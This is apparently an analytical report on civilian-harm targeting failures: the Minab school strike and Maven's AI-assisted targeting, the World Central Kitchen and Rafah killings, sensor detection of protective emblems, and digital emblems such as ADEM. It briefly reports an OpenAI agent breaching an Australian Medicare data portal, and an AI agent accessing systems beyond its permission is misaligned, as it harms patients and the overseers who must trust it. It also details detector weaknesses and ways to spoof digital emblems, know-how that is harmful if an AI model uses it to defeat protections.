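According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, far beyond the Joint Chiefs' usual 90-day limit for damage estimates. If that age is right, the image dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already visible. A newer image might have made no difference unless somebody compared it with the description on file.

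Military priorities may explain part of the neglect. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had paid less attention to Iran's navy. But Admiral Cooper testified in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which should have attracted more attention. The school was protected whatever the base's function, since a civilian building does not become a military objective by being near one. Planners who knew about the school might still have attacked an active missile base, but they would have had to take the school off the list of aimpoints and weigh the danger to the children, and perhaps use smaller weapons or strike when the classrooms were empty.

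### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Analysts could not update all the records before the attack began. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify a school, and nobody has reported that the people who approved the strike knew what the building was. This was therefore still a failure of recognition, although those people had reason to know that they might be wrong about the building.

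Two further reviews could have caught the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

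*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cites former military officials, reports that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly sent the target to an image-analysis program that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel. But without older pictures beside the new ones, reviewers had little reason to notice anything odd and request the comparison. Running it on every target by default would remove this problem.

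Commanders who ignore such warnings may also face legal consequences. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the duty to verify targets applies in this war as customary law. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires, and that the failure here was obvious enough to support that inference. American officials reply that their forces never deliberately target civilians. A court would want to know who saw the warnings and why they went ahead, so targeting software should record who overrides each warning and their reason.

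### Staff and time

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed staff cuts. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A US official told NPR that Central Command had a single staff member on this work. Such teams had helped confirm that targets were military, compile no-strike lists and suggest smaller weapons.

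The pace of the attack made the shortage worse. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At ten minutes per target, one civilian-harm reviewer would need about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, to check them, and ten reviewers would need a little over two such days. Ten minutes would be enough to open a recent image and search a map for the site, but little else.

Staff cuts cannot be the whole explanation. The gap between the databases existed in 2019, three years before Congress created the Pentagon's civilian-protection center, and a larger team might have trusted the same wrong entry. Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024, told AP that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there, and that the cuts then stopped work on updating it. The United States was also partly responsible for the time pressure. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg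 described an order for a large assault in the last days of February, but the senators pointed out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The United States chose the day the war began, and could have used some of those weeks to check the oldest records.

### Maven's role and the label "AI error"

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main targeting software. It suggests targets, helps staff rank them and choose munitions, and cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. It uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents.

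Accounts conflict on what Maven did before the Minab strike. According to The Decoder, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Albergotti's sources thought that the compound was on a list people had built over decades, and that the analysts who maintained it were at fault.

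The evidence supports Albergotti's account of where the error began. The building's military label goes back to its years as part of the base, and the missed note dates from 2019, long before language models were used in targeting. It is unknown whether Maven then moved the site up the target list for the first day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes the system involved as "purportedly AI-enabled." According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the text lists overreliance on AI as one of three causes.

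That cause became known only after Albergotti wrote in March. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some users were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider part of the program's job. An army can prevent this by recording which program or person performs each check, and by testing the program with a deliberately outdated record before anyone depends on it. Checking a record's age doesn't require AI, because a program only has to subtract one date from another.

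Palantir has since added a re-checking function to Maven. The company says it rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that would disqualify it, and flags errors and contradictions that human reviewers missed. Whether this would have saved the school depends partly on which sources the function checks. The database entry consistently described a military site, so checking that entry alone would reveal no contradiction. The function would need access to the tool with the 2019 note, to recent imagery or to the public internet. The outcome would also depend on whether a flag stops the approval or only adds to the alerts that commanders had already bypassed. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published these details, or an error rate.

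Staff who know that Maven automatically rechecks every target may look less carefully themselves. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article that relying on machine outputs could cut short human review.

Replaying the Minab file is a poor test of the function, because a language model trained on news from after February 2026 may recognize the school from reports of the strike. A tester should instead select other buildings that changed from military to civilian use, give the program only the records and images from before a cutoff date, and count how many it flags. The sample should also include buildings that stayed military, to measure how often the program raises false alarms.

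### Which check could have stopped the strike?

The easiest opportunity to correct the record came in 2019. If the analyst's finding had reached the target database, someone could have corrected the function code, and military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken an identified school off the target list. A separate entry on the no-strike list would also have exposed the conflict when staff compared that list with the target list. Humanitarian notification was a much weaker option, because the school had no aid group to report it and Iran would have had to send its enemy the coordinates of a building beside one of its own bases.

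An emblem would probably not have helped, since the Geneva Conventions provide none for schools. Aaj TV's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* describes a photograph of the school's alley that shows a "Girls School" sign, but planners choosing a target from satellite images would not have seen a sign at street level. The playground markings were visible from above, though a viewer had to work out what they meant.

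A program that compared images from 2013 and 2018 would have had a good chance of detecting that the building had lost its roads to the base and gained a wall and its own entrance. Those changes alone would not prove that the building had a new use, because armies also build walls inside their bases, and barracks have soccer pitches and places to assemble. Image models also misread scenes like these. But the program only had to establish that the building no longer matched its file, not that it was a school, to give reason enough to hold the strike until a person had looked.

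The school's online presence was stronger evidence, because it stated the building's use outright. The school had run a website for years, with dozens of photographs of pupils, and a local business directory listed it. Anyone designing an automated search should still expect three difficulties:

- **The name is not unique.** More than 30 schools in Iran are called Shajareh Tayyebeh, and English-language sources spell the name in several ways. The search should start from the target's coordinates and ask what is there.
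- **The address is in words.** The listing gave a boulevard, an alley number and the phrase "behind Asef Brigade". A program would have to turn that into a position precise enough to distinguish the school from the brigade.
- **The school had links to the Guard.** The network of schools serves families close to the Revolutionary Guard and promotes its outlook. A model that scores a site by its associations could read the website and become more confident that the building was military. The children were civilians whatever their parents did, so the program has to separate who runs or attends a place from what people use it for.

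The search takes little time, and targeting experts have since proposed an automated comparison with public maps as one remedy, according to The Decoder. This works only for places that have left public traces. The Minab school had many, but a school that opened last month in a borrowed house may have none.

All of these checks produce warnings, and commanders in this case had already bypassed warnings. A hold would have been harder to ignore. The software could block a target from approval until a named person had opened a recent image and recorded what it showed, and it could require a second person's consent for any exception. Commanders would object that if most of the records were old, this rule would have stopped most of the first day's list. That objection has some force against holding every target at once, but staff could run the image comparison and the map search first, then review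 the targets where either one contradicted the file. The school would probably have been among them. Senior officers could still order their staff to consent, but they would know that a specific building might be a school, and overriding the hold would be a more serious decision than dismissing a general alert about old data.

The missiles also hit a public health clinic on the base, which would have been harder to identify as civilian than the school. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base only around 2024, and local media reported that the Guard's commander-in-chief cut the ribbon at its opening in 2025. Correcting the target record in 2019 would not have protected the clinic, and neither would checking images from 2018. A reviewer would have needed the local news or a satellite image from the two years before the strike. A program reading the news would have had to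 conclude that the building was a civilian clinic even though the Guard's commander-in-chief had opened it.

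## Reading painted, lit and radio emblems with sensors

The school in Minab had no emblem for a camera to detect, but a hospital or an ambulance may carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. A program can recognize an emblem only if the sensor has recorded it. The emblems suit human eyes in daylight, but the first image of a target now often comes from a thermal camera on a distant drone.

### How a detector finds an emblem

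An object detector is a program that draws boxes around things in an image and labels each box. A common one, Faster R-CNN, works in five steps:

1. People collect example images and draw a box around every emblem. During training, the program predicts its own boxes, and an algorithm adjusts its settings to bring them closer to the drawn ones.
2. Given a new image, a neural network converts the pixels into a coarser grid of numbers that describe edges, colors and shapes.
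3. At each point of the grid, a second network tries boxes of several preset sizes and proportions. It keeps those most likely to contain an object, which are the candidate regions.
4. A final stage labels each candidate as a red cross, a red crescent or background, for example, and gives the label a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. The program discards overlapping duplicates and every box that scores below a threshold, and reports the rest.

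Suppose the program gives the cross on a dusty ambulance a score of 0.62. It reports the cross if the threshold is 0.5 but misses it if the threshold is 0.7. The score is not a probability, and unless the developers have compared scores with results, marks that score 0.62 might be real emblems 40 percent of the time or 90 percent.

The first step, training a model to find symbols, can take surprisingly few images. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Symbols in Engineering Drawings* (2022) describes a Faster R-CNN model that was first trained on everyday objects in COCO, a large public image collection, and then on symbols in 331 labeled images and their mirror-image copies. But engineering drawings are flat and clean, so an emblem detector also needs examples that are faded, torn, half in shadow or turned to any angle, because a roof can face any direction. It also needs look-alikes,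 such as the red cross on England's flag, so that it learns to reject them.

Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on video of a mobile military hospital. The model drew boxes around tents and trucks, and around the red crosses on them. When the box for a cross lay inside the box for a tent, a system could use a simple rule to infer that the cross was on the tent. They argue that this technology could have saved medical workers in Yemen.

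The demonstration shows that a standard detector can find clear emblems on a well-marked hospital. It included no count of the emblems the program missed or the objects it wrongly marked. It also did not measure how recall, the share of real emblems found, changes with distance, viewing angle, weather or damage. No public benchmark appears to provide these figures, so a buyer would have to ask the supplier for them or run the tests.

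### How many pixels an emblem fills

Distance matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels on the emblem. At 30 centimeters of ground per pixel, typical of high-resolution commercial satellite images, a 5-meter cross on a roof spans about 17 pixels and a 1-meter cross on a vehicle about 3. The arms of a standard red cross are a third as wide as the whole, so they are only one pixel wide when the cross spans three.

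| Ground per pixel | 5 m cross on a roof | Its arms | 1 m cross on a vehicle | Its arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 17 pixels | 6 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 10 cm | 50 pixels | 17 pixels | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 3 cm | 167 pixels | 56 pixels | 33 pixels | 11 pixels |

COCO classes anything that covers less than 32 by 32 pixels as small, and detectors generally do much worse on small objects than on large ones. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested a standard Faster R-CNN on aerial images of vehicles, ships, people and other objects. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The detector scored about 23 on objects of 16 to 32 pixels, 7 on objects of 8 to 16 pixels, and zero on anything smaller. Newer designs do better,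 and a red cross on white may be easier to detect than a gray car on a gray road. At 30 centimeters per pixel, though, the roof cross is still near the lower limit of what such a detector can handle, and the vehicle cross is far below it.

When a drone's camera zooms in, an emblem fills more pixels. With 1,920 pixels across a 2-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 9 centimeters at 5 kilometers, so a 1-meter cross spans 11 pixels. At a 10-degree view, the same cross spans about 2. The program may miss an emblem while the operator is searching a wide area and find it after the operator zooms in, which is a reason to require a close view before any attack.

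The viewing angle reduces the size further. A camera looking down at 20 degrees below the horizontal sees a flat roof foreshortened to about a third of its length, so the 17-pixel cross becomes about 6 pixels high. A sign on a wall can't be seen from the other side of the building. In February 2024 an Israeli shell hit an MSF building in Khan Yunis, in Gaza, and killed two women. According to the Israel Defense Forces' *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), the organization's name and emblem were on the front of the building, and the troops were behind it and lacked current information that it was an MSF site. Marks on the roof and every wall would make this kind of failure to see an emblem less likely.

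A detector needs to report one of three results: it found an emblem, it found none in an image clear enough to show one, or the image was too poor to tell. If it reports the last two the same way, an officer may conclude that a roof is unmarked when the image was too blurred to show an emblem.

### Why paint disappears at night

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature and their emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how readily they emit heat. Most paints have an emissivity of around 0.9, whatever their color. After dark, the red and white parts of an emblem are at nearly the same temperature, so they radiate almost equally and the cross blends into its background. On a sunny day, red paint absorbs more light than white and may become slightly warmer, so the emblem may show faintly until the paint cools. Devitt and colleagues warn that a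 colored marking may not stand out to a pilot who attacks using an infrared sensor.

Unlike thermal cameras, night-vision goggles amplify faint visible light and near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red, and display the result in a single color. Red and white paint both reflect near-infrared well, so the emblem also loses contrast in goggles. But a flashing lamp can be very bright in goggles, even though a thermal camera may register only a little warmth from its housing.

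### The World Central Kitchen strike

World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, put its logo on the roofs of its vehicles in Gaza to avoid being mistaken for fighters. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three of those vehicles and killed seven people. The fullest account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote for the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT).

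The charity had given the army's liaison office its route, a list of vehicles and photographs of its staff. The army put these details in an annex that it sent hours after the main order, and they never reached the brigade or the drone operators. That evening, eight hired trucks picked up food at a jetty, without logos because the charity wanted to limit looting. Permission to leave came late, and the convoy drove in the dark.

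Two drones began to follow the convoy. A locally hired guard on top of the third truck fired a gun into the air, and the brigade's fire support commander judged this consistent with a hijacking by Hamas, the armed group Israel was fighting. The liaison office could not reach the team directly, so it contacted the charity's American headquarters, which exchanged text messages with a worker at the warehouse, apparently until after the attack had begun.

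At the warehouse, two to four gunmen moved among the people around the escort vehicles. The brigade asked to strike the vehicles, but higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander also said there should be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. Then a drone operator mistakenly reported that a World Central Kitchen driver had put a gun into a vehicle.

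The guards drove north, and a drone tracked up to four gunmen into another warehouse. The charity's three vehicles drove west to the coast and turned south. Brigade staff decided that the vehicles had become lawful targets once they were away from the trucks. Between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m., the drones hit them one after another, as survivors of the first and second strikes moved to the next vehicle. Binskin reports the Israeli finding that the second and third strikes broke the rules of engagement because the brigade did not re-identify the occupants before firing.

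Accounts conflict on whether the roof markings were visible to the drone operators. Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024), published the day after the strike, judged that a roof logo was probably visible from above, depending on the drone's optics. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) says that its forces did not identify the vehicles as the charity's, but does not mention the roofs. Israeli investigators told Binskin that the drone operators could not see the stickers at night. BBC's *Israel-Gaza* says that the part of the black-and-white drone footage shown to journalists at a briefing appeared to confirm this. World Central Kitchen (2026) insists that the army had "full visual clarity on our clearly marked humanitarian vehicles".

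Binskin's evidence is the strongest. He explains that the operators had a sharper picture than the clip the army showed to diplomats, because editing and transmission had degraded the clip. But he watched 90 minutes of the unedited footage, and his report repeats the finding about the stickers without disputing it. The published findings do not name the sensor, but if it was a thermal camera, one would expect the operators not to see a sticker in the dark. A detector running on the same video would also have missed it.

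A readable logo might not have saved the workers, because the officers already knew they were watching an aid convoy and believed that Hamas had taken it over. According to Arab News' *Aid workers in Gaza killed by Israel due to guilt by association*, which summarizes interviews by The Guardian, Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who oversaw the strikes, said the workers were "not innocent because they were connected to Hamas", by which he meant their contact with the armed guards. Another officer said the second and third strikes were contrary to orders, because nobody knew who was in the vehicles. If Mendel's account is right, he would have considered the vehicles lawful targets even if he could have identified their owner from the logo.

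The movement plan would have been stronger evidence, because it listed the vehicles and the people in them. Software could have compared the convoy with the plan and triggered a hold, but only if someone had loaded the plan into the brigade's system. The hold would also have had to apply to each vehicle separately, so that approval for the first strike did not carry over to the next two.

In August 2026 Israel's chief military prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation. The IDF said there had been serious failures, but no reasonable suspicion of a crime given the sequence of suspicious signs. It listed the vehicles' leaving their agreed route as one of these signs, although Binskin had concluded that the decision to attack came before they turned south. DFAT's *Joint statement* with other governments called the outcome "shameful".

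### The killing of medics in Rafah

The dispute in Rafah, in southern Gaza, was over lights. Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers in an ambush position fired on a Red Crescent ambulance, which the army says they had identified as a Hamas vehicle. About an hour later, the soldiers fired on a convoy of ambulances and a fire truck that had come to look for the ambulance, and then on a United Nations vehicle. Fifteen people died in the three shootings.

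The army first said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals, but withdrew that claim after a video emerged from a dead medic's phone. Michigan Public's *Israeli probe into killing of 15 Palestinian medics finds 'professional failures'* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes flashing lights, visible logos, and medics who did not appear to be acting threateningly.

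The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) then said that, because of "poor night visibility", the deputy battalion commander who ordered the shooting at the convoy did not at first recognize the vehicles as ambulances and thought Hamas had sent them to help the first vehicle. A surveillance team had reported five vehicles approaching fast and people getting out quickly, but the summary does not mention the team reporting what kind of vehicles they were.

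According to Gulf Today's *Israeli probe into killings of 15 Palestinian medics in Gaza* (2025), the military said that the flashing lights were less visible on night-vision drones and goggles. Military experts disagreed in The Washington Post's *IDF says 'misunderstanding' led to killings of Gaza emergency workers*, saying that goggles would probably have amplified the lights and that the red flashes would probably have been visible to the naked eye. If the drone had a thermal camera, its operators might well have missed the lights. Soldiers with goggles are much less likely to have missed them, though glare could have hidden the logos beside the lights.

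Two investigations support the experts. Earshot and Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026) combined a 3D model of the site, echoes in the phone recordings and interviews with two survivors. It places the soldiers on high ground with a clear line of sight and concludes that they would have seen both the lights and the markings. The model's terrain data had a resolution of only 30 meters and could miss a low bank of earth, but the investigators also used photographs to refine the modeled terrain. They cite a Haaretz newspaper report that the army's own reconstruction, with the commanding officer present, found that the flashing lights would have been clearly visible from the soldiers' position. Haaretz also reported that the unit had been told to expect more ambulances in the area.

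According to the army's summary, ambulances had passed along the same road earlier that night, and the troops let them through because they saw no threat. If the soldiers recognized those vehicles as ambulances at the time, darkness alone does not explain why they failed to recognize the convoy.

Accounts of the deputy commander's mistake also differ. According to the army's written summary, he did not know the vehicles were ambulances; according to Gulf Today, he wrongly assumed that all the ambulances belonged to Hamas. An emblem detector could have corrected the first mistake by labeling the vehicles on his display, but not the second, because he would already have known they were ambulances. According to the IDF, the army opened a criminal investigation in August 2026 that may establish what he saw. The army maintains that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but The Washington Post noted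 that it had given no evidence, and the military acknowledged that all the emergency workers were unarmed and wearing paramedic vests.

### Lights, radio and infrared markings

After the World Central Kitchen strike, Binskin recommended markers that work day and night, reliable real-time communication, and sharing aid vehicles' satellite positions with the army. States had agreed on some of the technical means long before. Annex I of Additional Protocol I, amended in 1993, describes several signals that medical units and transports may use in addition to the painted emblem.

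| Signal | How it works | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit emblem | Lamps illuminate the painted mark at night | Eyes or a visible-light camera | Thermal cameras may still miss it |
| Flashing blue light | Medical aircraft use it to identify themselves, and ships and vehicles may too | Eyes or a visible-light camera | On the ground, other vehicles may use blue lights unless the parties agree otherwise |
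| Radio message | An urgency call and a medical identifier precede the position, route and timing | Someone listening on the right frequency | A person has to pass the message to whoever is about to fire |
| Radar transponder | A device answers a radar's query with an agreed code | A radar that sends such queries, and knowledge of the code | Few small drones or missiles carry one |

The annex also recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black primer. Near-infrared light passes through many red pigments, so the black layer underneath absorbs it and the cross looks dark in night-vision goggles. The primer does little for a thermal camera, which responds to heat. Metallic tape or foil works better for that sensor because it has a low emissivity, meaning it emits little heat. On a clear night it also reflects the cold sky, so a cross of tape looks dark against a warm roof. Cloud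 weakens the effect, because clouds are warmer than clear sky. The cross must also be large enough for the sensor to make out, and thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than daylight ones.

Infrared strobes are another option for vehicles. They are clearly visible through night-vision goggles but not to the naked eye, so a crew can signal to aircraft without drawing the attention of local gunmen who don't have goggles. But soldiers use similar strobes to identify their own forces, so the warring parties would have to agree on a flash pattern that means "medical".

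Software that judges one frame at a time can miss a flashing light. The original annex recommended 60 to 100 flashes a minute. If a lamp flashes once a second and stays lit for a tenth of that time, a single short exposure has a 90 percent chance of catching it dark. The program should therefore examine at least one second of video and look for a repeated pattern.

The lamps can also interfere with recognition of the vehicle that carries them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Nassi and colleagues (2025) studied how emergency lights affect camera-based driving systems, testing four detectors, including Faster R-CNN, with 14 lighting patterns. A detector's confidence score for a car rose and fell with the flashes, sometimes dropping below the threshold for reporting the car. The tests used road scenes, so they don't provide an error rate for a drone viewing an ambulance. But an emblem close to a lamp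 is exposed to the same glare and is much smaller than a car. Combining several seconds of video would help here too, since the emblem may be readable between flashes. A test of an emblem detector may miss this problem unless it includes footage of the same ambulance with its lights on and off.

### The cross-frequency emblem

A long-range missile may have no operator watching when it reaches its target, and its sensors may not include an ordinary camera. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, researchers at German military institutions, propose an emblem that such a weapon could read by radio. For a hospital or another fixed site, it would work in five steps:

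1. A beacon at the hospital sends out a radar signal that means "protected".
2. The weapon receives it, finds its own position by GPS and works out where the beacon is.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position.
4. If so, the weapon sends a radio query to the hospital, and an electronic tag there replies.
5. The weapon abandons the attack and steers away. In unclear cases, it asks a person.

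Each step guards against a weakness in another. A beacon alone could be placed anywhere, and a database alone may be out of date, as happened with the no-strike lists. But requiring every step to succeed creates more ways to miss a hospital. If each of three steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about 86 percent of the time. A safer rule would treat the first signal as grounds for a hold and use the later steps to decide whether to lift it.

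Electronic tags also leave a weapon little time to respond. By the paper's rough estimates, radar signals can carry 100 kilometers or more, but the best electronic tags reach only about 2 kilometers and simple ones a few meters. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers 2 kilometers in eight seconds, and in that time it would have to send the query, receive the reply and turn away. A single radar signal gives the weapon the direction of the source but not its distance, so the weapon would need several readings along its path or a beacon that broadcasts its coordinates.

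Hinck and colleagues consider this system unsuitable for wounded soldiers and mobile medical teams, who they say cannot carry a radar beacon. To protect these groups, they suggest tagging every portable weapon instead of protected people, and having autonomous systems spare anyone without a tag. This fits the legal presumption of civilian status better than an emblem does, since nobody would have to prove that they were protected. But every manufacturer would have to cooperate, and every existing rifle would need to be refitted. A fighter could also gain protection by removing the tag, and an army would hesitate to give its soldiers a device that answers an enemy's radio query.

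The 2023 paper gives no cost estimate, but its design requires a lot of equipment. Each site would need a beacon, a tag and a power supply, and each weapon would need receivers, a transmitter, software and a link to the database. Armies would have to refit older weapons or retire them. An attacker could jam the signals, or switch off the feature and blame a software fault. Someone could also put a beacon on an ammunition depot, which is why the design calls for cryptographic proof of who issued the emblem. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the proposal, appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal with funding from the German defense ministry. The proposal is most plausible for large hospitals and for new missiles that already carry suitable receivers, and it would do little against a cheap drone with only a camera.

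### When there is no emblem to read

World Central Kitchen is not a medical service, so it used its own logo instead of one of the three emblems. A detector trained only on crosses, crescents and crystals would not have recognized that logo even in daylight. Developers can add the logos of aid organizations, the letters "UN" and the marks for cultural property to the training images, but they would have to keep updating that collection, and small local charities may have no logo.

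Some medics remove emblems they are entitled to use. Ukrainian military medics have told reporters that they took red crosses off their vehicles and uniforms because Russian forces aimed at them. Armies also hide emblems for tactical reasons, since a white panel with a red cross can reveal the unit beside it. A NATO standard, STANAG 2931, covers when commanders may order medical emblems camouflaged. The trucks in the World Central Kitchen convoy were unmarked for a third reason, fear of thieves.

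A test that uses only marked vehicles will overstate how many the system protects. Suppose that 60 percent of the ambulances in a region display an emblem and the detector finds 90 percent of those. It then finds only 54 percent of all ambulances. Even if it found 99 percent of the marked ambulances, the overall share would rise only to about 59 percent.

Whether medics put their emblems back depends on what they expect the other side to do. Reliable detectors on an enemy's drones could make emblems safer to display if its forces held their fire when they saw an emblem. But a medic who sees a drone cannot tell whether its operators spare ambulances or target them.

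## Issuing and checking digital emblems

An attacker who arrives through a network can't see a painted or lit emblem. The attacker sees an internet address, perhaps a domain name, and some programs that answer requests, so a hospital's server looks like any other.

Attackers already reach aid and health systems this way. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* describes a 2022 attack on ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people, and one in May 2026 that exposed World Food Programme data on 600,000 households in Gaza. AI agents can get in too, even in peacetime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime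 minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A digital emblem would give software something to look for. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the ICRC. State B releases malware that spreads by itself through the computers that manage State A's military supplies. Reconnaissance shows that some of the systems in the malware's path carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so State B changes the program to spare them.

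### What the emblem has to do

In that example, the validator (the person or program that checks the emblem) works for the attacker, which makes the requirements unusual. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out these requirements in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The emblem must be hard to fake, because an army will ignore a mark that its enemy can copy onto a command server. It therefore needs a digital signature and a firm link to the thing it marks.

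Checking for an emblem must also be undetectable, a property that *ADEM* (Linker and Basin, 2023) calls covert inspection. An army looks for an emblem shortly before it attacks, so a defender who could see the check would have an early warning. Defenders could also put emblems on machines just to find out who was looking.

The emblem must not help an attacker break into the device, so Liskij and colleagues require that a check reveal nothing private about it, such as its software versions, running programs or secret keys.

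An organization must be able to remove its emblem if it decides that the emblem attracts more attacks than it prevents. Fainchtein and colleagues define removal to mean that nobody can tell afterwards that the asset ever had an emblem. Expiry does not meet that definition, because an expired emblem still identifies the machine as a hospital's. Expiry does help when a server loses its protection because an army takes it over, since it limits how long the old emblem remains valid.

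Finally, the system must work without a central authority. Under the Geneva Conventions, states and other competent bodies authorize the use of the emblems, and two states at war are unlikely to accept a registry that either of them runs.

Undetectable checking makes later investigations harder. Fainchtein and colleagues describe three levels of proof: that the emblem was available at the time of an attack, that the attacker retrieved it, and that the attacker verified it. Undetectable checking rules out the second and third. A prosecutor could still show that the attacker was able to find out that the target was protected, but would need other evidence to prove the attacker knew.

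### The Authentic Digital Emblem, step by step

The ICRC chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations with states, experts and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes the emblem in detail. A hospital in a country at war could, for example, use it to mark the server that holds its patient records.

1. **Create keys.** The hospital generates a root key pair. The private half makes signatures, and anyone can check them with the public half. The hospital also makes a second pair for everyday signing and uses the root key to vouch for it, so the root key can stay offline.
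2. **Commit to the key.** The hospital obtains a web certificate that contains a fingerprint of its root key. Certificate issuers record such certificates in public logs, so the hospital cannot show different keys to different people or later deny having used one. Its website must identify it clearly.
3. **Get endorsements.** An authority, such as the health ministry, signs a statement that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The statement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem may last. Other authorities can add their own endorsements.
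4. **Sign the emblem.** The hospital signs a short message with its name, the server's domain name or internet address, and start and end dates. The emblem in the specification's example lasts about 31 days.
5. **Publish it.** The hospital puts the emblem and its endorsements in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and addresses. Linker's companion draft *ADEM* (2026) stores each of them as a text record under the server's name.
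6. **Find it.** State B's program looks up the text records for the server's name. Internet providers and other companies run relay servers for such lookups, so the request need not come to the hospital directly from State B.
7. **Check it.** The program tests every signature and date, follows the chain from the emblem to the root key, and confirms that the emblem stays within the limits that the authorities set.

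The last step does not end in a simple yes or no. ADEM has eight possible results:

| Result | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Somebody has claimed protection without signing the claim |
| Invalid | A signature, a date or a link in the chain failed |
| Signed (trusted or untrusted) | The signatures fit together, but may not lead to a known organization |
| Organizational (trusted or untrusted) | The root key belongs to the organization named in the emblem |
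| Endorsed (trusted or untrusted) | At least one other organization vouches for that key |

"Trusted" means the validator already trusted one of the keys involved. State B's army may not trust State A's health ministry, so an endorsement from the ministry alone would probably produce "endorsed, untrusted". If a neutral state or organization whose key State B accepts has also signed, the result is "endorsed, trusted". A hospital should therefore seek an endorsement from someone the likely attacker trusts.

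Under the specification, every result except "invalid" marks the asset as protected, even when the claim is unsigned. But Linker strongly advises validators not to accept a signed, untrusted emblem until they have confirmed its key another way. An attacker's software could follow both rules by pausing the attack when a result is weak, while a person tries to confirm the key.

ADEM is harder to use on shared machines. An emblem covers every program reachable at the marked address, and Linker allows emblems only on assets with no unprotected use. Many small clinics rent space on a server that hosts dozens of unrelated websites at one address. A strict reading of the rule would bar them from marking the shared address, so they would have to pay for their own.

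Small organizations would also need someone to guard the root key, obtain the endorsements and renew each emblem, perhaps every month. A missed renewal leaves the server unmarked. Stéphane Duguin, who heads the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost and that some organizations may lack the money or skills to adopt it. ADEM allows a simpler signed emblem for emergencies, when an organization can announce a public key but has no time to set up the rest.

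A lookalike domain name can also mislead a validator. In *Digital Emblems*, a separate draft on architecture, Rosenberg (2026) points out that a name written with a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as one with a Latin "a" but leads somewhere else, and calls choosing the right domain an unsolved problem. A fake authority could use such a name to endorse a fake hospital. Software that compares the authority's key with a stored copy would detect the fake, but a person reading the name might not.

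ADEM's most serious weakness is that it marks an address rather than the machine an attack would hit. Liskij and colleagues describe two ways for State A to exploit this. Its network staff could give the hospital's address to a military computer, or they could relay the military computer's traffic through the hospital's server so that it appears to come from the hospital. In both cases, every signature would still be correct.

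### Oblivious Digital Tokens, step by step

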